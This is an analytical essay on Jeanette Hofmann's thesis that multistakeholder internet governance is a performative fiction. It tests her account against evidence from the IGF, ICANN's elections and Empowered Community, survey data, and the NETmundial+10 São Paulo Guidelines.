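# Jeanette Hofmann's argument that multistakeholder governance is a fiction put into practice

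## What Hofmann means by calling multistakeholder governance a fiction

Multistakeholder governance is a way of making or discussing rules in which governments, companies and civil society take part as recognised groups, often with technical experts and academics. In a multilateral process, only governments decide. Multistakeholderism is the belief that multistakeholder governance is the right way to govern a field, and it has been especially strong in internet policy since the early 2000s.

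Jeanette Hofmann, a political scientist, has studied that belief and worked among the people who hold it. She heads a research group on the politics of digitalisation at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center and is professor of internet policy at the Freie Universität Berlin, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's staff profile, *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann*. She took part in the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held from 2003 to 2005, and in the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the annual UN meeting that grew out of it. She later co-chaired the committee behind NETmundial+10, a 2024 meeting on how to improve such processes.

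Hofmann's *Multi-stakeholderism in Internet governance: putting a fiction into practice* (2016), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, argues that multistakeholder governance is a fiction. A later book chapter, *The Multistakeholder Concept as Narrative* (2020), is an updated and shortened version of the article, according to its first note. In the chapter Hofmann writes less about fiction and more about narrative, but centres the argument on the same three promises and illustrates it with the same two organisations.

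### A popular idea with a poor record

Representing interests by group is an old practice. Hofmann begins with the International Labour Organization, which dates from 1919 and brings together representatives of governments, employers and workers. The hope is that if a great diversity of opinion is sorted into a few identifiable groups and those groups negotiate, everyone affected will accept the result, including people who took no part. Multistakeholder arrangements apply the same design to problems that cross borders, usually with civil society organisations in place of trade unions.

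The word "multistakeholder" emerged in the 1990s. Early examples of multistakeholder bodies are the Forest Stewardship Council of 1993, which sets standards for forestry, and the World Commission on Dams, which sat from 1998 to 2000. The word entered internet policy with the World Summit on the Information Society, where governments demanded a say over technical bodies that had developed without them. In the Internet Governance Project's *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024), Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, dates the internet community's adoption of the word to between 2002 and 2005. Hofmann gives 2005 and argues that the word succeeded because it offered a middle ground in the dispute over private and public regulation of the internet, which had paralysed much of the summit.

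The idea has since spread so far that the UN's Sustainable Development Goals include partnerships among governments, business and civil society as a goal in themselves. Yet Hofmann reads most case studies as reporting disappointing outcomes. Why does the model keep growing more popular despite these findings?

Much of the evidence for bad performance comes from environmental policy. Hofmann relies above all on Pattberg and Widerberg's *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development* (2015), a review of the research literature that the two political scientists also discussed with large civil society organisations at two events in 2014. They define success as solving the problem a partnership set out to solve. Their figures draw on a 2012 study of some 340 partnerships registered with the UN in connection with the 2002 development summit in Johannesburg. More than five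 years on, about 38 per cent showed little or no measurable output. Of the rest, 42 per cent (86 partnerships) were doing things not directly related to their stated goals. Together, these two groups made up 211 partnerships, roughly three in five. Only 15 per cent of all partnerships indicated a budget plan, and 30 per cent seemed to have any staff.

Pattberg and Widerberg also compared the partnerships with their advocates' claims. The partnerships did not write new norms where governments had left gaps, did little to carry out existing agreements, and failed to include previously marginalised groups. Some helped contested technologies, such as nuclear energy and biofuels, gain recognition at the UN. The GAVI Alliance, which spreads immunisation, and the Forest Stewardship Council were exceptions and proved highly effective.

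These numbers show that most of the partnerships fell short of their own goals, but not that governments acting alone would have done better, because they measure each partnership against its stated goals and not against a treaty on the same subject. The sample also provides no direct evidence about the internet. Pattberg and Widerberg conclude that partnerships can be improved, and they list nine conditions for success, such as precise goals, steady funding and regular monitoring. Hofmann leaves such improvements to others and asks why people want the model in the first place.

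The puzzle has persisted since the article was published. The twenty-year review of WSIS in 2025 reaffirmed the language of multistakeholderism and made the IGF permanent, but according to CircleID's commentary *Internet Governance in 2026*, permanent status has not given the IGF authority.

### From fiction to practice

Scholars have offered several practical explanations for the model's rise: cross-border problems outgrew the competence of international organisations, private and mixed bodies began to regulate what governments left alone, and civil society pushed for a voice. Hofmann finds all of these plausible and examines the hopeful story they share, that multistakeholder governance can remedy known defects of world politics.

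Hofmann calls multistakeholderism a fiction to mean that the term gives coherence to a reality that is often "messy, incoherent and ambiguous", not that it creates a reality that does not exist. The word is not an accusation of lying. Hofmann explains this most explicitly in the abstract of the working-paper version, *Multi-Stakeholderism in Internet Governance* (2016), in a sentence missing from the published article's abstract.

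In the 2020 chapter, Hofmann bases this argument on a general view of politics drawn from four writers. Yaron Ezrahi, a political theorist, holds that politics needs fictions because they let people treat shared ideas as facts and act on them. "Civil society" is one such idea. Nobody can point to it on a map, yet officials consult it, fund it and reserve seats for it. Widely shared ideas of this sort are called imaginaries. The philosopher Charles Taylor stresses that they carry strong norms, because they describe how society should work as well as how it does. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology in society, defines imaginaries as collective beliefs, adopted by institutions, about how society functions and how people ought to live.

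Hofmann takes the element of plot from the historian Hayden White, who argued that scholars turn scattered facts into a meaningful account with the same plots that nineteenth-century novelists used: satire, tragedy, comedy and romance. She classes the multistakeholder account as a romance, the plot in which the struggle for a greater good earns some reward. In this account, even the unruly world beyond the nation state can change for the better.

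Three promises give the story its content, and each answers a real complaint.

The promise of global representation responds to the complaint that governments negotiate international rules out of reach of the people who must live under them. Hofmann quotes a 2004 UN report that described the problem as a mismatch, with the substance of politics globalising fast while its main institutions stayed national or local. Multistakeholder processes are supposed to bring in a wide range of views, strengthen marginal groups and offset the influence of powerful ones. They are therefore usually judged by how much of the diversity of affected interests they include and how evenly they balance those interests.

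People in a democratic state can consent to the rules and remove those who make them, but they can do neither in global policymaking. The promise of democratic policymaking across borders is to remedy this. Under the proposed remedy, communities of interest would stand in for territorial constituencies, so people who register domain names, for example, would form a public as the voters of a district do. Open procedures would then provide the accountability that elections provide within a state.

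Multistakeholder governance promises better outcomes because intergovernmental negotiation is slow and lacks expertise, and because many governments disregard human rights, particularly in internet policy. Companies and civil society are expected to contribute knowledge, skills and money, and to shame those who misbehave. Participants are also expected to learn from the search for consensus.

Hofmann finds one larger hope behind all three, that the right procedures can extend democracy beyond national borders. The account's appeal comes far more from that hope than from any record of success.

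Hofmann argues in the 2016 abstract that multistakeholderism is performative, meaning that it describes the world and also sets expectations, objectives and benchmarks for the people in it. Participants who identify with its story of inclusion and bottom-up policymaking struggle to reach its goals, including goals that Ezrahi would call a publicly "believable impossibility". The phrase fits an aim that nobody can fully achieve but that a public can believe in firmly enough to organise around. One such aim is giving a voice to everyone affected by a rule about the internet, who number in the billions. Participants who believe in this aim will still create seats for missing groups, start consultations and protest when a region has no speaker. Their efforts produce a real institution, though it never matches the one that multistakeholderism describes.

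Hofmann follows this effort at the IGF and at the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the US nonprofit that sets binding policy for domain names. According to the 2020 chapter, Hofmann combines a literature review with long experience as a participant. This experience gives access to the daily work that outsiders rarely see, but it also means that the evidence for what participants believe comes largely from one observer's interpretation.

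### Three other readings

Madeline Carr, a scholar of international politics, explains the multistakeholder model in terms of power, whereas Hofmann treats it as a story. *Power Plays in Global Internet Governance* (Carr, 2015) argues that such attractive concepts can discourage scrutiny, because anyone who opposes the model appears to oppose freedom and democracy. Carr draws on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's idea that dominant groups can rule by consent when others accept their programme as serving everyone. On this reading, the model favours the US government and others with similar interests, who set it up. Large American companies add to American power instead of balancing it, and civil society lends the process legitimacy while changing very little. Carr cites the preparations for a 2014 conference in Brazil, when the main international business lobby proposed five people for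 a coordinating committee, all of them Americans working for US companies. Carr also acknowledges that the model has strengths, such as its use of expertise that diplomats lack.

Much of this is compatible with Hofmann, who also notes that the pressure to take part leaves little room for independent criticism. They disagree about who creates the story. Carr argues that it has promoters who benefit from it, while Hofmann argues that no single actor can write a public discourse, even though the power to shape one is very unequal. Carr better explains American support for the model. Civil society's support is harder for Carr to explain, because civil society gains least on Carr's evidence, yet Hofmann calls it the "most ardent advocate" of multistakeholder representation. Gramsci's idea of consent can explain this only if combined with an account of why the story appeals to people it does not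 serve, which Hofmann provides.

Mark Raymond and Laura DeNardis, two scholars whom Hofmann cites, treat multistakeholder governance as a family of institutions that differ in who takes part and who holds authority. It makes sense to classify such varied institutions. Carr draws on an earlier paper of theirs that divides internet governance into six areas and 44 tasks, and observes that civil society is the main actor in none of them. If Raymond and DeNardis are right, multistakeholder governance is too varied to judge as a whole. The partnership figures support them, since GAVI and the dormant partnerships shared little beyond the label. This would explain part of Hofmann's puzzle, because people may favour the model based on the cases that work. But it explains only supporters who look at results. Raymond and DeNardis remark, in a line that Hofmann quotes, that multistakeholderism "is sometimes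 viewed as a value in itself".

Julia Pohle, who like Hofmann works at the WZB, questions what should count as a result. *Multistakeholder governance processes as production sites* (Pohle, 2016) follows a UN working group that met four times in 2013 and 2014 to recommend how to implement "enhanced cooperation" on internet policy, a phrase that negotiators had deliberately left vague in 2005. The group had 42 members, 22 of them from governments, and received 69 survey responses totalling more than 500 pages, but it ended without recommendations. Pohle still credits it with a "discursive achievement", because on a few questions, including some governments' wish for a new UN mechanism, members moved from outright opposition to discussing alternatives. On this view, producing shared meaning is itself a result, which researchers miss if they count only final documents.

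Pohle observes that members' positions did not follow the official stakeholder categories and that important conflicts arose within the groups as well as between them, which directly supports Hofmann's argument. Pohle's defence of the model is limited, though, because it claims a gain only in some instances, and hardly any meeting can fail if any shift in a discussion counts as success. Hofmann also concludes that the concept's achievements probably lie mainly in helping people make sense of their field, but measures this against the original promise of better outcomes and argues that the shift of attention from results to process needs explaining.

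### Whether failure can count against a fiction

Hofmann comes close to saying that the idea of multistakeholder governance looks impossible to refute, writing that the hope of democratising global regulation "seems to withstand all evidence to the contrary". She intends this as a criticism of committed believers, who can always treat a shortfall in representation as a reason for more outreach rather than a reason to doubt the model.

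The individual promises of multistakeholder governance are easier to refute. Researchers can count who holds the seats, ask whether participants can overrule or remove decision-makers, and, as Pattberg and Widerberg did, compare output with stated goals. But these tests do not refute the general belief that the next reform will succeed where the last one failed.

Hofmann's own theory has a version of the same problem, because one can call the fiction performative if participants strain to meet its promises and say it has faded if they stop. The theory would still be in doubt if organisations that profess the three promises put little effort into them, or if loyalty to the model simply tracked money and influence, as a blunt version of Carr's reading would predict. Hofmann documents a great deal of effort, but the chapter includes no comparison with a field where people stopped believing a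 similar story, or with participants who do the same work without believing. Her claim that belief produces the effort is therefore a persuasive interpretation that she illustrates more than tests.

Asked whether it is time to abandon the multistakeholder approach, Hofmann also predicts that narratives may fade gradually, but not without others replacing them, and she recommends criticism that makes them less romantic. A dispute in 2024 lends this some support. Mueller wrote in the Internet Governance Project's *The Debate Over Multistakeholderism* (2024) that the term had never described a governance model and had always been "a compromised Public Relations concept". Alexander Klimburg, a writer on cybersecurity policy, replied in CircleID's *Multistakerholderism and Its Discontents* that it was a "powerful normative tool" which had helped to save the internet's existing institutions during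 WSIS. According to Klimburg, Mueller wanted the internet community to declare its support for "self-governance" instead. That is also a romantic narrative, in which the network broke free of states and can rule itself.

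## How the promises fared at the Internet Governance Forum and ICANN

Hofmann examines multistakeholder governance's promises of representation and better outcomes at the IGF, and its promise of democracy at ICANN. The IGF, founded in 2006, only holds discussions, while ICANN, founded in 1998, makes binding rules.

### Seats and categories at the IGF

Governments fixed the stakeholder categories before the IGF existed. Their 2005 WSIS outcome document listed governments, business entities, civil society and intergovernmental organisations, the same groups they had used throughout the summit. According to Hofmann, civil society and the technical sector (the engineers and organisations that keep the network running) objected from the outset that the list misrepresented them, and asked for separate categories.

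The dispute matters because the categories determine each group's share of seats on committees and workshop panels. If engineers count as civil society, an engineer on a panel takes a place that a human rights group might have had. The engineers have since won part of the argument. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which concluded the WSIS+20 review, lists "technical and academic communities" beside the older groups. But it also repeats the 2005 definition of internet governance, which mentions only governments, the private sector and civil society.

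Hofmann borrows a word from the scholar Dmitry Epstein and writes that people must constantly "enact" the categories, because the groups do not exist in nature. In a 2010 book she cites, Mueller described participants spending "countless hours" holding the groups together and negotiating the boundaries between them. He gave Hendrix (2025) an example in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*. At NETmundial, a 2014 conference in Brazil, anyone who wanted to speak from the floor had to choose between lines for governments, civil society and business, and the lines took turns.

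Many people could have belonged to more than one stakeholder group. Hofmann, an academic, served on ICANN's Nominating Committee and then joined the German delegation to WSIS as a civil society member, as the media theorist Geert Lovink noted in his interview with her in *Open Ends*. People in different groups can also share opinions, as Pohle observed in her UN working group. Hofmann finds the problem worst for governments and civil society, whose members disagree most among themselves. Civil society therefore has the most difficulty fitting into the multistakeholder model, although it is the model's strongest supporter.

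Clear stakeholder categories would not guarantee that the right people take part. The UN General Assembly counted more than 170 national, regional and youth forums around the IGF, but still called for measures to bring in more people from developing countries, particularly in Africa. *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (Jongen and Scholte, 2021) reports that Europeans and North Americans form a large majority at ICANN meetings. Mueller blames the time and money that participation requires, and told Hendrix that only specialists and companies with a business interest can keep it up.

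People inside ICANN see the imbalance. For *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, Jongen and Scholte (2022) asked 467 board members, staff and other participants to rate how unequal influence was along five lines. Almost half gave the highest possible score to the gap between people with advanced English and people with little or none, and 40 per cent gave it to the gap between the Global North and the Global South. They rated the gaps by race, age and gender as smaller, although women saw a larger gender gap than men did.

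### Fifteen steps and a board vote

Hofmann concedes that ICANN never calls itself a democracy. She judges it by the principles of representation, openness and transparency in the 1998 US government white paper that led to its creation, and by a 2013 ICANN guide that puts individuals, industry, non-commercial interests and government "on an equal level". She also points to five tests by the political theorist Robert Dahl: effective participation, equal votes, enlightened understanding, control of the agenda and the inclusion of all adults. Dahl meant them for associations, so they apply to ICANN even though it is not a state.

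ICANN's most formal policy process has at least 15 steps. Participants identify an issue, go through rounds of reports and public comment, and send a recommendation to the board. ICANN's staff then advise the board, which makes the final decision. Hofmann calls the staff "a very influential but informal filter" between the public process and the board. ICANN has made the earlier steps more open over the years, but who has the authority to decide has hardly changed. ICANN meets Dahl's criterion of participation much better than his criterion of control of the agenda.

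Users once had a more direct say in who sat on the board. When ICANN began, Mueller and others wanted its members to elect directors, and the US Commerce Department agreed that ICANN needed a membership with some role in choosing the board. ICANN delayed, and then cut the number of elected seats. In 2000, voters elected outspoken critics to the board, including a member of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. Mueller told Hendrix that the other directors isolated them, and ICANN later abolished the elections.

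Hofmann gave Lovink a similar account but stressed how the other groups justified disqualifying users. ICANN's inner circle attacked the election as unrepresentative. It was, but nobody had expected a globally representative vote, and no other group could have met that standard either. Many countries were missing from ICANN's committee of governments, and only a tiny minority of the internet industry took part. Yet the other groups disqualified only users for being unrepresentative. The 2002 reform left users with one non-voting liaison on the board.

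Hofmann and Mueller both wanted a more democratic ICANN, and the election had brought Hofmann brief international fame, so neither is impartial. ICANN's defenders could also reply that a director who claims to speak for all users should face a harder test than one who speaks for domain sellers, because the claim is much larger. That would justify asking for a better election, but it does not explain why the reformers took away the vote. Users have since regained some representation, because the At-Large community, ICANN's network of user groups, now fills a seat on the board. But as Jongen and Scholte observe, its participants choose themselves and have little systematic contact with the wider public.

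### The Empowered Community

ICANN's participants gained a stronger check on the board when the US government gave up its oversight. This mechanism, the Empowered Community, dates from 2016, not 2019 as Hofmann writes in her chapter. ICANN's board approved the necessary bylaws on 27 May 2016 (Sanchez Ambia and Eisner, 2016, *New ICANN Bylaws*). They took effect when the US role ended on 30 September 2016, according to slides by the ccNSO (2017), ICANN's body for country-code domains such as .fr.

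The Empowered Community is a legal association of five ICANN bodies representing country-code domains, generic domains such as .com, the registries of internet addresses, governments and individual users. Together they can remove directors, recall the whole board, reject budgets and ordinary bylaw changes, and take ICANN to court. Changes to the most important bylaws need their approval. They cannot write ordinary policy or propose a bylaw, according to BTW Media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member*, so the 15-step process still ends with the board.

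To block an ordinary bylaw change, one of the five bodies must accept a petition within 21 days and find a second body to support it within another seven. After a public forum, the bodies vote. At least three must usually support rejection, and no more than one may object. Rejecting a budget requires the support of four.

The users' body, the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), has used these procedures twice. In 2025 it asked the board to reconsider its delay of a review of ICANN's own accountability. The country-code body shared the concern but wanted to rethink the reviews before starting another, and no other body joined. In May 2026 ALAC petitioned against a bylaw amendment that would "suspend ICANN's obligations" to hold such reviews while the community reconsidered them. ALAC (2026) told the other bodies that perhaps "remaining in breach is better than sidestepping the bylaws in this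 way". The ASO (2026), which represents the address registries, replied that it had received no input in favour of the petition. No other body supported the petition, and it lapsed in June without a public forum.

BTW Media argues that the mechanism suits extreme misconduct by the board better than everyday grievances, because five bodies with different interests seldom find the same problem urgent. It works more smoothly when they already agree. In July 2026, four of the five approved changes to the rules for overseeing ICANN's central registries, while the governments abstained. At the forum on those changes, participant Avri Doria said she had been part of "several unsuccessful appeals" to the Empowered Community and was "very happy to see that the mechanisms exist" (ICANN, 2026). Her remarks fit Hofmann's account, in which ICANN's participants respond to democratic defects by fighting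 for more accountability and do not question the multistakeholder approach itself.

The powers are still real. Users lost their elected directors in 2002 and had no comparable way to overrule the board. Since 2016, participants have been able to overrule it if they can form a coalition, which makes ICANN more accountable than Hofmann's brief mention of the mechanism suggests. But it is accountable to five organised bodies, and most internet users belong to none of them.

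### What counts as an outcome

The IGF's founding mandate allows it to discuss public policy, advise on it and help others cooperate. Participants have argued ever since about what this work should produce. Some wanted recommendations and doubted that talk alone would change anything. Others believe that the discussion itself helps people develop common norms. In 2012 a UN working group proposed as a compromise that the forum take up specific policy questions and document the range of opinions on each. Hofmann observes that the forum's defenders usually judge it by its process, and that its participants disagree about what counts as an outcome. The variety of its participants gives the IGF's conclusions legitimacy but also makes them harder to reach.

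Hofmann reported in 2020 that nobody had studied the IGF's impact empirically. Jongen and Scholte measured a related subject, people's confidence in the IGF. In 2018 and 2019 they interviewed 467 ICANN insiders and 62 regular IGF attendees who took no part in ICANN. Respondents rated their confidence in six institutions from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high).

| Institution | ICANN insiders | IGF regulars outside ICANN |
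|---|---|---|
| Internet Engineering Task Force (technical standards) | 3.14 | 2.80 |
| Regional registries (internet addresses) | 2.99 | 2.28 |
| ICANN | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| IGF | 2.02 | 2.52 |
| National government | 1.96 | 1.58 |
| International Telecommunication Union (UN agency) | 1.50 | 1.71 |

As one would expect, people who attend the IGF rate it more highly than people who attend ICANN do. These scores don't measure whether the forum changed any law, company or network.

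WSIS+20 made the IGF more secure but did not settle the argument. The UN General Assembly adopted the result by consensus on 17 December 2025, according to the ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*, though Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* reported that the United States dissociated itself from some provisions. The Assembly made the forum permanent, promised it a stable secretariat and asked the Secretary-General for a plan to fund it. The forum must now report its outcomes to other UN bodies, and the Assembly called on those bodies to take them into account. The forum must also work on a dialogue among governments in which all stakeholders take part.

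The Assembly praised efforts towards "more substantive outcomes" but did not define what counts as a substantive outcome. The duty to report may matter more than the praise, because someone must decide each year what goes into the report. Mueller expects little from any of this. In an interview with Hendrix several months before the decision, he said that the UN had never been relevant to the main debates on digital policy and questioned whether the IGF was the right place to hold them.

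### Did the fiction change what people did?

Hofmann's boldest claim is that people who believe in multistakeholderism act differently because of it. The end of US oversight is the best evidence for it. American officials had presented ICANN as a private body open to all stakeholders while they kept final authority over it. Other governments complained about this during WSIS, without success. At a UN telecommunications conference in late 2012, Mueller told Hendrix, they were "beating the US over the head with the contradiction". The Obama administration decided that the best way out was to do what the US had originally promised. It also made reform of ICANN's accountability a condition of giving up its authority, which led to the creation of the Empowered Community.

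US interests explain the timing better than the contradiction does, since the contradiction was just as plain in 2005. By 2014, Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance programmes had increased the pressure on the US to leave, and it had little to lose by leaving. Years earlier, Hofmann had told Lovink that American power over the list of top-level domains was largely a theoretical concern, because the US government would never dare to switch off .fr or .jp.

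Interests alone explain less about who took over. Many developing countries had wanted a UN agency to have a larger role. The US government instead left authority with ICANN and its participants, and it could hardly have chosen an intergovernmental body after praising the multistakeholder model for so long. Carr would probably answer that this solution also suited American companies, and she would have a point. Hill (2016) argued in *Internet governance, multi-stakeholder models, and the IANA transition* that the handover was not a good example of best practice for multistakeholder models.

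Reformers failed in the other two episodes. In 2002 the stronger groups used the ideal of representation to remove the weakest group. In 2026 ALAC appealed to ICANN's own written rules and found no allies. Holding ICANN to its language seems to work when somebody powerful also wants the change. People other than reformers use this language too. van Klyton, Arrieta Paredes and Soomaree (2018) studied how people speak at ICANN and concluded that business participants, who sound hesitant but resolute and keep their arguments simple, help to produce hegemony, the rule by consent that Carr also describes.

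In surveys, Jongen and Scholte found that confidence in ICANN differed little between sectors. On a scale of 0 to 4, the domain industry scored 2.45, other businesses and civil society both 2.39, and governments, which have a secondary role at ICANN, 2.58. Participants from Africa, Latin America and much of Asia had somewhat more confidence than Europeans. These results count against the idea that support for the model simply follows power, since business would then have the most confidence and civil society much less. But the people closest to the centre did have the most confidence, with 3.11 for staff and 3.00 for the board, against 2.45 for other participants.

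The survey may also have missed people who stopped attending because they lost faith in ICANN. Jongen and Scholte partly make up for this with a second survey of 860 political and social leaders who did not work on internet policy. Half gave no opinion of ICANN. The rest had moderate confidence in it on average, with the lowest confidence in the Philippines and South Africa, whereas ICANN participants from such regions were relatively positive. Jongen and Scholte suggest that ICANN's spending since 2012 on participation from under-represented regions may explain the contrast. Through that spending, ICANN brought its conduct closer to the promise, though it may also have acted out of self-interest, since it has long competed with the UN for its role. One leading figure told them that ICANN had spent a lot of its energy, money and time on "selling the idea of ICANN".

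Hofmann's account of loyal believers fits one result from Jongen and Scholte's 2022 article especially well. Participants who saw large inequalities of language, race, age or gender had no less confidence in ICANN than those who saw none, even if they belonged to the disadvantaged group. Only perceived inequality between North and South made a difference, with each extra step on that scale going with 37 per cent lower odds of higher confidence.

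Participants gave other reasons for their confidence, such as accountability and success in solving problems, so it was not necessarily blind faith. *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN*, which draws on the same survey, also links confidence to many features of how the organisation works. Much of the loyalty to ICANN may therefore rest on the belief that it does its job. Hofmann leaves too little room for this because she attributes the appeal of multistakeholderism far more to its story than to its results.

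### Mueller's case for self-governance

Mueller would judge ICANN by a different promise, that people who build and use the internet can govern it themselves, free of state control. He defends this idea in *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace*, his 2025 book on the end of US oversight, and in the interview with Hendrix. He agrees that it was naive to think that more participation would make everything better. But he is impressed that a transnational community created a new institution and, after a struggle of 15 to 20 years, freed it from the control of the most powerful government in the world. He argues that governments are too nationalistic to agree on global rules, cause many of the problems they claim to solve, and suffer from the same imbalances of power as private bodies.

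This is a serious answer to Hofmann because it replaces an impossible promise with one that ICANN has largely kept. The confidence scores lend it some support, since ICANN insiders have the most trust in the engineers' task force and the address registries, where governments have no formal role, and the least in the intergovernmental telecommunications agency. But that support is limited, because the insiders chose to work in a body that keeps governments at a distance, and IGF regulars rank the IGF, a UN forum, above ICANN.

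Mueller's own history also gives governments a larger role than his ideal allows. The Clinton administration invited the internet community to create ICANN, the Commerce Department pressed ICANN to accept a membership, and the Obama administration made it reform its accountability before giving up US oversight. ICANN abolished its elections when left to itself. No government now has such leverage, so future pressure on the board has to come mainly from the Empowered Community and the courts. Mueller does not claim that the model will work everywhere. He told Hendrix that purely private multistakeholder institutions do not seem able to impose hard regulation, and that neither nation states nor agreements among them seem likely to provide the answer.

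## NETmundial+10, the attempt at reform that Hofmann co-chaired

Hofmann had argued that multistakeholder governance promises more than anyone can deliver. In 2024 she helped lead an attempt to deliver more of it, as one of five co-chairs of the committee behind NETmundial+10, a meeting in São Paulo on 29 and 30 April. The meeting adopted the São Paulo Guidelines, which set out how to run a multistakeholder process. The guidelines address several faults that she had described as a critic, but she did not mention her theory when she presented them a month later, so the link between the two is an inference.

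### The first NETmundial

NETmundial+10 took its name and method from the 2014 conference in Brazil. In 2013, after Snowden's disclosures, Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, told the UN that US surveillance was unacceptable and that the internet needed new rules. Hofmann recalled what followed in a May 2024 talk to network operators, which RIPE's Cooperation Working Group transcribed. Rousseff seemed to want governments to negotiate the rules among themselves, but ICANN's president, Fadi Chehadé, went to Brazil to argue for a multistakeholder process. They eventually agreed on a conference open to governments, companies, civil society, engineers and academics.

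A committee consulted the public online and drafted a text, which the participants revised over two days. The result combined principles with a roadmap. Hofmann told RIPE that the organisers won over the governments by using wording that governments had already accepted at the UN, which the organisers collected on the last night. Nearly all the governments present then consented. In a later webinar, which eco's *Advancing Multi-Stakeholder Models in Internet Governance* (2024) summarises, she said their endorsement gave the document an almost official status.

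Hofmann told RIPE that the UN had "more or less managed to ignore" the 2014 text, which supporters had expected to set the standard for everything that followed. The drafting method may help to explain this. Because the text was made of phrases governments had already approved, they could easily sign it, but it asked little new of them.

### From survey to statement in thirty days

Brazil's Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), itself a multistakeholder body, announced the second meeting in early 2024. The preparatory committee ran an online consultation from 1 to 15 April. The preliminary text is dated 25 April, four days before the meeting opened. An overview by NETmundial+10 gives the number of participants from each group.

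| Group | Written contributions | Participants, on site and online |
|---|---|---|
| Civil society | 62 | 186 |
| Academia | 30 | 111 |
| Private sector | 27 | 101 |
| Technical community | 21 | 108 |
| Governments and intergovernmental organisations | 14 | 108 |
| Youth | no separate count | 27 |
| Total | 154 | 641 |

NETmundial+10's final statement (2024) gives a total of more than 700 participants, but a committee member reading it aloud said "more than 800", according to the machine transcript in Digital Watch's *Closing plenary* (2024). The committee's chair, Renata Mielli, explains in CGI.br's *NETmundial+10 Multistakeholder Statement* (2024) that 700 was a provisional figure. The organisers later removed duplicates and entries that did not belong, leaving 641 "selected participants" from over 60 countries.

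Respondents to the consultation ranked twelve draft guidelines and put first the one on giving participants the information, resources and skills they need. When asked to name up to three guidelines that current processes failed to apply, they also chose this one most often, 62 times. Because respondents chose to take part, the results show what committed participants felt they lacked, not what internet users in general want.

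As in 2014, speakers lined up by stakeholder group, this time behind five microphones. Each speaker had two minutes. The organisers also labelled online participants by group and called on them in the same order, although the meeting's final text warns against rigid categories. The final report (NETmundial+10, 2024) lists comments from the floor, including one that calls two-minute interventions a "sterile solution". That comment apparently referred to UN consultations, but this meeting used the same format.

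Staff noted each comment, merged those that made the same point and gave the committee lists without names or organisations. This stopped famous names from adding weight to comments, but it also hid how many people had made each comment and which groups they came from. Two drafters for each section then revised the text, and the committee discussed it late into the night and through the next day. Seven members, not including Hofmann, read the final version aloud at the closing plenary. Participants adopted it by what Jorge Cancio, a Swiss official on the committee, called "rough consensus". Because the text is collective, no line can safely be taken as Hofmann's own view.

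### What the guidelines ask of organisers

The São Paulo Guidelines are non-binding and consist of thirteen general guidelines and twelve steps, from defining the issue to monitoring the results. NETmundial+10 offered them to help people set up new processes and as a way to assess processes that are multistakeholder "only by their name". The guidelines were also meant to inform the work of intergovernmental bodies.

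Under the opening guideline, organisers should be "mindful of power asymmetries" and give participants the means to take part effectively. The twelve drafts in the consultation had not mentioned power. In Digital Watch's *Workshop 11* (2025), a record of a later discussion, Cancio recalled long arguments over whether to name big technology companies and the divide between the global North and South. The committee named neither. The guideline supports weaker participants but sets no limits on powerful ones. That support would help someone who cannot afford to travel or cannot follow the jargon, but it would not have helped ICANN's users in 2002, because a lack of skills was not why they lost their elected directors.

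The guidelines go further towards meeting Hofmann's criticism of stakeholder categories. Organisers should identify stakeholders "as inclusively and flexibly as feasible" and include individuals and communities whom a decision affects. According to the statement, nobody should be shut out because of "an outdated categorization". Hofmann linked this to the disputed language of the 2005 WSIS document. She told RIPE that organisers should consider what is at stake, what expertise they need and what would be effective, and then decide whom to include. People would no longer have to fit into old groups, but whoever runs the process would have more power, since a fixed list at least guarantees each group a place.

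Organisers should also report how they considered people's input and give their reasons. Jordan Carter, a committee member from the technical community, said that during the 2024 negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy, outsiders could not see how decision-makers had used their contributions. This guideline is the easiest to check, because anyone can compare the submissions, the reasons and the final text. Following it would also expose the sort of informal filter that Hofmann found among ICANN's staff.

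### Malcolm's harder test

Nine years earlier, Jeremy Malcolm, a lawyer and internet policy advocate, had also tried to separate real multistakeholder processes from imitations. Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, complained that the label had stretched to cover corporate self-regulation and the whitewashing of government policy. He wanted something like a "quality seal", based on four questions:

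- Does the body hear from everyone with a significant interest in the problem?
- Does it balance their power so that they can agree on policies in the public interest?
- Are the body and its participants accountable to each other?
- Can the body make decisions itself, or does it have a working link to an institution that can?

The guidelines largely cover the first three questions, but Malcolm is blunter about balance. He argues that everyone with an interest has an equal right to take part but that their views should seldom carry equal weight. A body that sets privacy standards, for example, should listen to Facebook but not let Facebook's view override those of governments and civil society. The São Paulo text calls for "equal footing" and also recognises that roles differ from issue to issue, but it does not explain what to do when the two conflict.

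The guidelines have no real counterpart to the question about authority. They call for organisers to open up decision-making and set up ways to carry out decisions, but a forum that decides nothing could follow nearly all the other steps. Malcolm would call such a forum "multistakeholder" only if it had a link to someone with authority, and he found in 2015 that the IGF had no such link. The São Paulo statement proposed the IGF as caretaker of the guidelines.

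Malcolm also distinguishes two ways of balancing interests. A body can give seats to fixed groups, or it can rely on discussion in which people must defend their positions in terms of the common good. He considered the 2014 NETmundial a notable attempt at the discussion model. The 2024 meeting mixed the two, with fixed groups at the microphones and consensus as the aim. Two-minute speeches leave little time to answer an argument, so much of the deliberation probably took place in the committee. Carter said of UN processes in 2025 that "three-minute interventions at a microphone are not the way to do it", yet he praised NETmundial+10 as a great example of dialogue.

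### Hofmann's modest claims

Hofmann's remarks were more cautious than the statement. She told RIPE that the organisers had acted because the multistakeholder approach seemed to be in decline. She said fewer organisations took it seriously, and in many it had become "lip service" that no longer shaped decisions. She also saw no innovation in it.

Paul Rendek, a member of the audience, asked why his community should invest resources in the new document. Hofmann replied that it "won't change the tide in the UN", which was leaning towards decisions by governments alone. She thought organisations that want access to intergovernmental talks could cite it, and organisations that run multistakeholder processes could measure themselves against it.

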